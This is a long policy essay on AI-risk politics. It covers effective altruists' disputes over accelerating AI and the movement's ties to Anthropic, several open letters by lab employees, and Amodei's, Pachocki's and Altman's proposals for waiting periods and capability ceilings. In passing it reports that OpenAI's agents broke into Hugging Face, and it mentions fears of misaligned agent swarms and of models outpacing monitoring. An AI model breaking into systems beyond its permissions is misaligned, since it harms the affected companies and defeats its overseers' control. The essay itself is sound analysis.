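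| How much time is left? | Only a few years | Enough to pass laws and enforce them | Too little to wait for a treaty | Decades, or enough to fix faults along the way |
| Can governments help? | Yes, by enforcing a halt | Yes, with narrower rules | Perhaps, but too slowly | They usually restrict too much |
| What will China do? | Hold back if others do | Steal models that labs don't protect | Take the lead if careful labs stop | Plays little part in Barnett's case |
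| How much are earlier benefits worth? | They can wait | A lot, but safeguards come first | A lot, and revenue buys influence | Enough to outweigh a small risk |

Two people with the same estimate of the risk of disaster can want opposite policies. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch and did not join Mechanize, wrote that he would not delay AI by 100 years even if this cut the chance of it being bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, because almost everyone he knows would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it made the risk 100 times smaller. Someone who cares as much about people born in the next century as about people alive today would readily accept the delay for the reduction from 15 percent to 1 percent.

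Sevilla was mostly weighing the interests of living people against those of future people, and effective altruists have never agreed on how to do that. Critics called his reasoning selfish, partly because he had used the word himself, but nearly everyone alive today has the same interest in not waiting a century.

Grace thinks people give up much too easily on coordinating with China. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Chinese leaders also don't want to lose power to a machine. Shulman described the opposing view, that a permanent Chinese dictatorship would be worse than the risk of AI turning on people. That view can justify racing only if the risk from AI is fairly small or the dictatorship is very likely.

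### What is known about members' opinions

Barnett says that most effective altruists disagree with him about speeding up AI, and the reaction to Mechanize suggests that most do. Nobody can estimate the percentage who disagree from that reaction, because angry people comment more than people who don't mind.

The research group Rethink Priorities has run the EA Survey for many years, asking members of the movement how much priority different causes deserve. The respondents are volunteers, recruited largely through the movement's own websites and newsletters. The questions about causes can't distinguish the four positions, since Elmore, Greenblatt and Karnofsky would all presumably give AI a very high priority. A survey about policy would need separate questions about a pause by one company, a worldwide pause and a job at a lab, because a member could easily favour a worldwide pause and taking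 a lab job but oppose a pause by one company.

*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. If this one observer's impression is correct, a survey of effective altruists will miss many of the people who care most about AI, and could show interest in AI falling while it was growing. People who leave because they are tired of hearing about AI would distort the results in the other direction.

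Votes on the Forum are a poor guide to readers' views. Elmore's 2023 post received 263 points and Barnett's 2026 essay received 64, which fits the idea that more readers prefer caution. But Barnett's April 2024 list of optimistic beliefs about AI received 134, and one reader who found his defence of Mechanize unpersuasive asked others not to vote it below zero, because the reader thought it deserved a hearing.

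### Ties to Anthropic

Effective altruists have been close to Anthropic since it began. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety, led its first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's most famous donor, put in about $500 million through his companies in 2022. The companies collapsed later that year, and he went to prison for fraud. The administrators sold the Anthropic shares to repay creditors, so the movement got none of the proceeds.

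Effective altruists also have close personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, and both he and Carlsmith moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, has served on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. In 2021 few people took extinction from AI seriously, and most of those who did knew each other, so it isn't surprising that they founded a company together, invested in it and sometimes married. Nobody could have known that the company would be worth more than a trillion dollars five years later. If a careful lab reduces the risk, these investors spent their money very well.

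The ties are still a large conflict of interest. If each of Anthropic's seven founders is about as rich as Amodei, their pledges to give away most of their shares come to roughly $76 billion. If charities favoured by effective altruists received a tenth of this, a law that halved Anthropic's value would cost them $3.8 billion. Somebody who runs one of those charities might believe in such a law and still find reasons to delay supporting it.

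An investor in Mechanize reported giving about $450,000 to animal welfare in five months, and said he would have given less without the investment. The animals are better off whatever his motives were. But a movement that funds good causes with shares in AI companies has a financial incentive not to conclude that those companies should stop.

The ties have not stopped everybody from speaking out. 80,000 Hours gives cautious career advice, and some of the company's harshest critics come from the same circles. It is harder to know how many others have softened a criticism because of a grant or a friendship.

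The movement's treatment of Mechanize is a reason for some suspicion. When Mechanize launched, one Forum user feared it would be another Anthropic, a company with ties to effective altruism that ends up making AI more powerful. An Anthropic employee replied that Anthropic's founders set out to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize claimed hardly any altruistic purpose. That distinction between motives is fair, but Anthropic has surely done far more than a small start-up to advance AI. Anyone who condemns Mechanize for speeding up the technology and excuses Anthropic must therefore think that Anthropic's safety work makes up for a much larger acceleration.

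## What lab employees have signed together

Employees of rival labs have signed at least four public letters together since 2024. Letters are easier to interpret than forum comments because readers can see what was requested and count the signers. The number of signers rose from 13 for the first letter to more than 1,300 for the fourth, but the requests also changed, and the fourth letter's were much more appealing to companies.

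### "A Right to Warn", June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements. It asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. To drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their shares.
2. To provide an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
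3. To let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last promise goes furthest, because it would protect people who reveal a company's secrets. The signers accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first, but only once a proper one existed.

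Eleven of the letter's 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, all from OpenAI. Of the five who still worked at a lab, only Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave his name. This fits the letter's claim that employees fear retaliation, though some may have stayed anonymous just to avoid awkward conversations at work.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the signers were protesting the agreements that stopped them from giving details.

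OpenAI had an anonymous hotline by then and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so the committee wasn't much use to anyone who wanted to complain about him. Anthropic gave up its own non-disparagement terms that July, which met part of the first demand, but nobody has shown that it did so because of the letter.

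One of the letter's signers, William Saunders, testified to the US Senate in September that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves (Saunders, 2024). He asked for an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency, whereas the letter had only asked companies for promises.

### The statement for SB 1047, September 2024

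Three months later, lab employees backed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and protected employees who reported risks. Both houses of the legislature had passed it, so it needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature.

In their statement of 9 September, the employees supported the bill and argued that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signers, mostly current or former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but also xAI's head of legal. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113. Some signed anonymously, but it is unclear how many.

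Tech.co counted 37 signers who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They are a small group, but their signatures are unusually informative because they publicly contradicted their employers on a law that would have cost those employers money. Anthropic's staff had an easier choice because Amodei had written in August that the amended bill could meaningfully reduce serious risks, although parts of it still concerned him.

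Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that he then convened a group of experts to work out a framework for regulating frontier models. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a transparency law weaker than the one the employees had asked for, which would have required safeguards.

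### "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026

The third letter was about military use, and someone who had never worried about extinction could sign it. The US Department of War wanted AI companies to let it use their models more freely. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for "domestic mass surveillance" or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. The letter asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing these uses too.

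The Google and OpenAI employees who signed an open letter thought the government was playing the companies off against each other. If Google's managers expect OpenAI to accept the government's terms, refusing would lose Google a contract without preventing anything. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". By signing, employees showed managers at both companies that either company would face objections from its own staff if it gave in.

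The list of signers grew quickly. The Decoder first reported nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 in total on 27 February. A day later there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The organisers checked that all of them were current employees but let them withhold their names from the public list, which some did. The total eventually reached nearly a thousand.

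OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, which two of its researchers publicly criticised, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. At Google, more than 100 AI employees wrote separately to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits. More than 560 then asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They argued that harmful uses could happen without employees knowing, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. This is a good argument for the stricter demand, because a promise about how the military will use a model offers little assurance if nobody at the company can check.

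### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The fourth letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Zvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter argues that leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It concludes that society may need a way to gain time that it doesn't currently have.

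The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anybody to slow down now, although Gold, reporting for CNN, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) more accurately described a request for tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

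The letter doesn't specify the tools, but the hardest problem is probably verification. If America and China agreed to limit AI research, each would want to know that the other wasn't secretly continuing it. Zvi points to research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its developer reports enough about how it ran the model. An inspector might use this to check whether a data centre had done the work its owner claimed. Such methods and treaties take years to develop, which is a strong reason to start before anyone is sure they will be needed.

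The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, 1,224 a day later and, according to Willison, 1,324 by 2 August. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list from the first day, shows that 267 of the original signers (24 percent) were anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and a few signers came from smaller companies. Zvi noted that xAI was missing.

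Many of the signers were senior, including Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever. Some signers worked outside safety. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month and that he didn't know where this would stop.

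OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough. Anthropic said its research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

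This letter is very different from the one supporting SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed. A company that helps write a petition presumably makes sure it can accept the result, but its leaders may also have meant what they signed. In September, Pachocki went considerably further in a blog post, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

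People disagreed about whether the letter would achieve anything. One of Zvi's readers argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get Altman back, and that the American government had little interest in giving international bodies a say over AI. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because politicians know they don't understand the subject, and a credible signal gives them political cover to act. They could both be right, since politicians who have that cover may still not want to act.

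### Why people who disagree could all sign

Seventy of the first-day signers left public comments, and these show how little they had to agree on.

| Question | One signer | Another signer |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI already moving dangerously fast? | Not yet (Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic) | Yes, and it is quite scary (Max Kaufmann, Anthropic) |
| Will a slowdown be necessary? | Perhaps never (Dawn Song, Meta) | Every path without one soon looks frightening (David Clyde, OpenAI) |
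| What about China? | America should keep its edge (Dylan Moore, OpenAI) | China has shown interest in cooperating, so work with it (Michael Thiessen, Google) |
| How much should governments do? | Nothing expansive or excessive (Joshua Achiam, OpenAI) | Pass binding rules now (Francesca Surraco, Anthropic) |
| How bad is the outlook? | Good outcomes are the most likely (Nate Kratzer, Meta) | The industry's course is "insane and suicidal" (Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, Anthropic) |

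They could all sign because the letter asks for an option, and an option can be worth having even if you will probably never use it. Let q be the chance that the world will need to slow AI down, V the harm that a well-prepared slowdown would then prevent, C the cost of preparing, and M the harm to be expected from governments misusing the tools. Preparing is worthwhile if

qV > C + M

As an invented example, suppose V is 100, C is 1 and nobody expects misuse. Preparing then makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of needing a slowdown above 1 percent. Someone who puts it at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent should both sign, though they would disagree about much else.

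If M is 20, however, the chance has to be above 21 percent. So a colleague might have refused to sign because she was more afraid of what governments would do with the tools, not because she was relaxed about AI.

Several people signed despite this fear. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, thinks many proposals for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few people. He signed because he expects a mechanism invented in a crisis to be even worse. In terms of the formula, he thinks early preparation makes M smaller.

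The same text could also appeal to people with less noble motives, such as an executive who wants to slow down rivals or look responsible without any immediate sacrifice. Readers can't tell them from sincere signers, because the letter didn't require anyone to give anything up.

Zvi thinks the letter is very well worded. It separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, uses "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and does not spell out that the danger might be extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose comments Zvi reprints, was glad the letter existed but objected to much of this wording. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean either that models break into other companies or that machines replace humanity, and that readers would probably think of the first while many signers meant the second. He would have written that society "may need the option to stop before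 automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Zvi prefers Soares's sentence but thinks many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". If he is right, the letter got its 1,324 signatures partly because its request was mild.

### What share of staff signed

The evening the letter came out, Andrew Trask compared the list of signatories with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. By his figures, which Zvi reprints, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

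The DeepMind figure is too high because the list includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while Trask's headcount of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google. The other two figures are more useful, but LinkedIn is a rough guide to who works where, because some people forget to update their profiles when they leave and others have no profile. The list also kept growing, and the table allows for both problems.

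| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, according to LinkedIn | 5,567 | 10,473 |
| Signers on the first day | 533 (9.6%) | 330 (3.2%) |
| If all 190 people who signed by 2 August worked there | 723 (13.0%) | 520 (5.0%) |
| Range if LinkedIn is also wrong by up to 20% either way | 8–16% | 3–6% |

The third row rests on a deliberately extreme assumption that can't be true of both companies. Even under that assumption, at least five out of six Anthropic employees and more than nine out of ten OpenAI employees had not signed by early August.

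The share was probably higher among researchers. Both companies employ many salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, but most signers who gave a job title had a technical one, though a few were recruiters or account managers. If half of Anthropic's staff were technical and they made up 90 percent of its signers (both figures are guesses), about 17 percent of its technical staff signed on the first day. The share was surely higher still among the most senior people.

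Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's. Its staff may worry more, as one would expect given its founders' worries. The difference could also be because its chief executive had signed, and because friends who work together tend to hear about the same petitions.

### What signing and silence leave out

Coxon signed the letter as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later he resigned and raised the possibility of a temporary ban, which readers could not have predicted from his signature. Carlsmith and Hubinger also signed, but they stayed. Many of the 1,064 people who signed on the first day without commenting may likewise want to go much further than the letter, while many others may not want to go beyond it.

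A signature is also stronger evidence that an employee cares about an issue when her company disagrees with her. An OpenAI employee who supported SB 1047 in 2024 was opposing her company, so she probably cared a good deal. An Anthropic employee who signed in July 2026 was agreeing with her chief executive, and perhaps a few people signed mainly because their managers had.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. An employee might not sign because she thinks AI is safe, distrusts the government, finds the letter too weak, never signs petitions or was on holiday in late July. Fear of her employer is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2024, since two of the companies had endorsed the letter and she could sign anonymously. But the organisers presumably still had to check where she worked, and a very cautious employee might not have trusted them with her name.

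### Should safety staff say more?

Some people think safety staff owe the public much more than a mild joint statement. In 2025, two writers on AI risk argued that any lab employee who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. They also wanted others who worry about AI to praise those who speak out and be deeply sceptical of those who join a lab and stay silent.

They had three main reasons. The first was that governments can't agree to stop a race unless it is widely known that the people in it want to stop. Politicians who hear that experts fear extinction sometimes ask whether those experts actually support stopping, and silence suggests that they don't. The second was the familiar worry that a lab gradually changes the people who work there, since a view is harder to drop unnoticed once they have stated it in public. The third was that if nobody has to say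 anything, people who join for the money can pass as people who joined to reduce the risk.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with nearly all of this. They thought a ban had no realistic chance, and they didn't think alignment was so hard that every other plan would fail. They expected a public call for a ban to go unnoticed or to annoy senior managers, who might then see safety staff as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. They recommended writing internal memos and showing colleagues frightening examples of what current models do.

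This researcher also explained that employees usually need their company's permission to talk to journalists or go on a podcast. Someone who says alarming things probably won't lose their job, but may not get permission again. The researcher therefore advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company is not saying everything they think. This advice is useful, but it rather supports the critics, because most listeners will not follow it and will conclude that the experts are calm.

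The critics replied that a lab that stops its safety researchers from saying such things is using them to reassure the public, and that those researchers could do equally good work elsewhere. One former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind had come to agree with them. At both companies, he had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, which was stronger at OpenAI. In hindsight, he often could not identify anything concrete to fear.

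One OpenAI employee opposed any ban or pause but defended a colleague's right to call for coordination. Another OpenAI employee, who works on capabilities, considered dangerous superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades was tiny. This person was happy to speed up AI and opposed a pause because people would lose the benefits, but would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. A safety researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter now thought it premature. They worried that asking for a pause too early uses up political support that will be more valuable later, when there is better evidence and AI can do more of the safety research.

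The objection about timing seems to me the strongest of these, but it applies only to demanding a pause today. Anyone who believes a coordinated halt would be better than the race can still say so. The worry about annoying managers has also weakened, at least at Anthropic, where Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon in September 2026 and kept his job. But he is a well-known team leader, and a new recruit might reasonably expect less tolerance.

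The DeepMind researcher had also said they would be shocked if even 50 of the thousands of lab employees publicly asked for everyone to be shut down, themselves included. The July letter doesn't refute this, because its signers asked only for tools. Hardly any of the 70 comments mention a ban. Micah Carroll of OpenAI came closest when he wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

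In the 2025 debate, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities said a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would probably be better than the present course, though they would rather slow development by a factor of five to ten. They kept building because they wanted Anthropic to have more influence, but said they would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way. The July letter showed employees like this one that at least 330 people at OpenAI wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many of those would stop building if others did.

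## What the companies ask for, compared with their staff

In July 2026 Amodei and Pachocki joined more than 1,300 lab employees in signing a letter asking for tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. By September both thought a slowdown was becoming necessary, and they began to ask for much more than they had in the letter.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had frightened him. He thought that within six to twelve months a stronger swarm of agents, no better aligned, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes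 his estimate that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment research first could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed letting outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic, a step the company could take alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and direct access to staff, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editing. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, which would require the US government to exempt them from antitrust law, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian states.

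Infobae objected that the evaluators would let others check what Anthropic was doing without slowing it down. That was a fair description of the September commitment. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists five requests:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
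2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a still more powerful one.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

These are serious restrictions, but their effect depends largely on who enforces them. Zvi supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He also says that labs have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

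The waiting period is the most novel request. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The comparison is apt because, if each new generation of AI has to wait 90 days before it can work on the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however quickly AI does research. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26.

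If building a generation of models takes 120 days, a 14-day wait allows 2.7 generations a year and a 75-day wait allows 1.9. If automation cut the building time to 10 days, the figures would be 15 and 4.3. The longer wait would therefore slow development most in the situation Amodei fears. But a lab might move forward in many small steps, none big enough to trigger the wait, while older models carry on with the research.

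### OpenAI's ceiling

Pachocki has had this worry since at least mid-2023. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night that year when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office wondering how to alert everyone else, though they also went on building the machines.

In that September essay, he asked for mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. He said OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but that this would not be enough.

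On 22 November he proposed a way to decide when to hold back. He wrote OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the perplexity scores that Zarkesh praised OpenAI for publishing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of L means that the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a geometric mean probability of e^(−L).

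| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next surprising abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A system that solves open problems in mathematics scores about ten percentage points higher at prediction than a fluent chatbot. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a maximum score until they can monitor models better, for instance with a replacement for reading the reasoning that models write out.

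He concedes that labs use different test data and, like Zarkesh, that the score misses improvements made after pretraining. The second problem is severe because, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 could therefore have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pachocki also proposes using other measurements, and a limit would have to rely heavily on them.

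Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, with limits that society could raise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. Here they ask for more than Amodei, whose safety thresholds would allow any level of intelligence that a company can show to be safe. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for someone who loves technological acceleration, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

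But Altman and Brockman are much vaguer than Amodei about enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they give governments no specific role and don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI's scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. That is a very good argument for an outside inspector, which Pachocki suggested in September but they left out.

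### Support from rivals, and resistance

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support for Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Such support requires little of them. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and he sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of self-improving AI.

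Mistral, a French company that publishes its models for anyone to download and modify, told Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everybody is itself a risk. Mistral was responding to its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, not to a proposed slowdown, but the objection also applies to OpenAI's plan for agreement among labs, though it is weaker against a public regulator. Mistral also has a commercial reason to object. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a power to block releases would threaten Mistral's business more than Anthropic's.

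### What holding back has cost

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given something up. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, its six-week delay would use up about half its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because research continued and the company can use the time to prepare a better training run.

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but The Business Times' *Beyond our control* describes this as a rebound from a fall the week before. So the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. The hold on general releases could cost more if it lasts, since Google is selling new models in the meantime.

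OpenAI says its September halt came at "a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. Publishing its perplexity scores probably put it at some disadvantage too. Altman said in September that going public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. OpenAI's finance chief had already told employees that 2027 was the earliest likely date, so waiting was probably not much of a sacrifice.

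### The record on bills

The companies' record on actual legislation is more mixed than their essays suggest. A bill close to passing may hurt a company much more than publishing an essay does.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, safety duties in California (2024) | Asked for a weaker bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
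| SB 53, transparency in California (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked that companies meeting federal or European standards count as compliant |
| Three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment (2026) | Supports them | Supports them |

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California to remove from SB 1047 the power to punish developers for poor safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Legislators largely did so, and Amodei then wrote that the bill was probably worth having. In his recent essays, however, he wants a government to be able to block a model before it does harm. He could reasonably have changed his mind, because the models of 2026 are far more dangerous, but the California employees and academics who wanted the stronger bill in 2024 were asking for something closer to his present view.

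In a letter to the bill's author that August, OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Preferring one national law is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company when Congress isn't about to pass one, because the company would then face no such rules at either level.

Amodei was more consistent in 2025. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he opposed the ban because it would stop states from acting while offering no national policy. He wanted a federal law requiring labs to disclose how they test their models, and warned that their incentive to disclose this voluntarily might weaken as models became more powerful. Anthropic and several rivals later weakened their promises to pause.

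Supporting SB 53 was fairly easy for Anthropic, which already published most of what the law requires. The law can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one that is "for real". Any company would be tempted to promise less in the document that can get it fined, so a disclosure law may lead companies to promise less without making them act more cautiously.

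Both companies have a poor record on protecting employees who report dangers. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic still supported SB 53, which contains such protections. Both companies have since improved their whistleblowing policies, but a policy protects employees less than a law does, because the company they want to report can rewrite it.

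### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser who dismissed Coxon's warning as a mere forecast, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. The economic argument behind this is simple. Some compliance costs are roughly fixed, because a company needs much the same lawyers, auditors and reports whatever its size. If they come to $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $40 million loses half. The large lab may even come out ahead if the rules remove enough competitors. (These figures are invented.)

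Anthropic's best reply is that small companies needn't pay. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare companies that aren't at the frontier, and SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. Training a frontier model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, so another $20 million for compliance is unlikely to stop a company that wants to do it.

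This reply doesn't apply to mid-sized companies. One with $600 million in revenue would be above the threshold and spend 3.3 percent of its revenue on compliance, 33 times the large lab's share. Sacks's argument is strongest for companies of about this size, because they would be at a real disadvantage.

The effect on competition also depends on the rule. Audits and risk reports cost every company about the same, so they favour the biggest. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier puts the leader at a disadvantage, because the leader cannot use its best model for research while the others catch up. A ceiling on capability would let everyone else reach the leader's level. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore much more convincing against audits and risk reports than against measures that would slow AI down.

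Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he says complying with regulations shouldn't protect a company from being sued. An industry usually wants both such a law and such protection in exchange for accepting regulation, so it's hard to see why a company mainly seeking regulatory capture would give them up.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, raises another objection, which Freedom Bunker quotes alongside the usual complaint about incumbents. He says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. I find this more worrying than the compliance costs. Officials who could block a model could use that power to punish a company they disliked, and exempting start-ups wouldn't prevent that. Letting a court review such decisions would help if it could act fast enough.

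### Telling concern from interest

A sincere executive and a cynical one could have written much the same essays, so their timing and the risks of publishing them are better evidence of motive than their content. Some readers took the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's share offering. Amodei asked for stricter rules after the offering had raised its money, which is evidence against the simplest version of this theory. He still had a share price to think about, though, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely, which would give any company a good reason to propose a version it could accept.

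Support for export controls tells us little, since most of the cost would fall on Nvidia, which makes the chips, and on Chinese labs. Better evidence would come from cases where the two motives lead to different behaviour:

- When Congress drafts a bill, Anthropic's lobbyists could defend a 60-day wait in private or quietly try to get it down to 14. Their letters and proposed amendments would show which.
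- Anthropic could keep to the longer wait itself when it has the best model and a rival is close behind.
- OpenAI could accept an inspector with power to enforce a limit that it was about to reach before anyone else.
- Either company could support whistleblower protections that let its own staff disclose trade secrets to a regulator.

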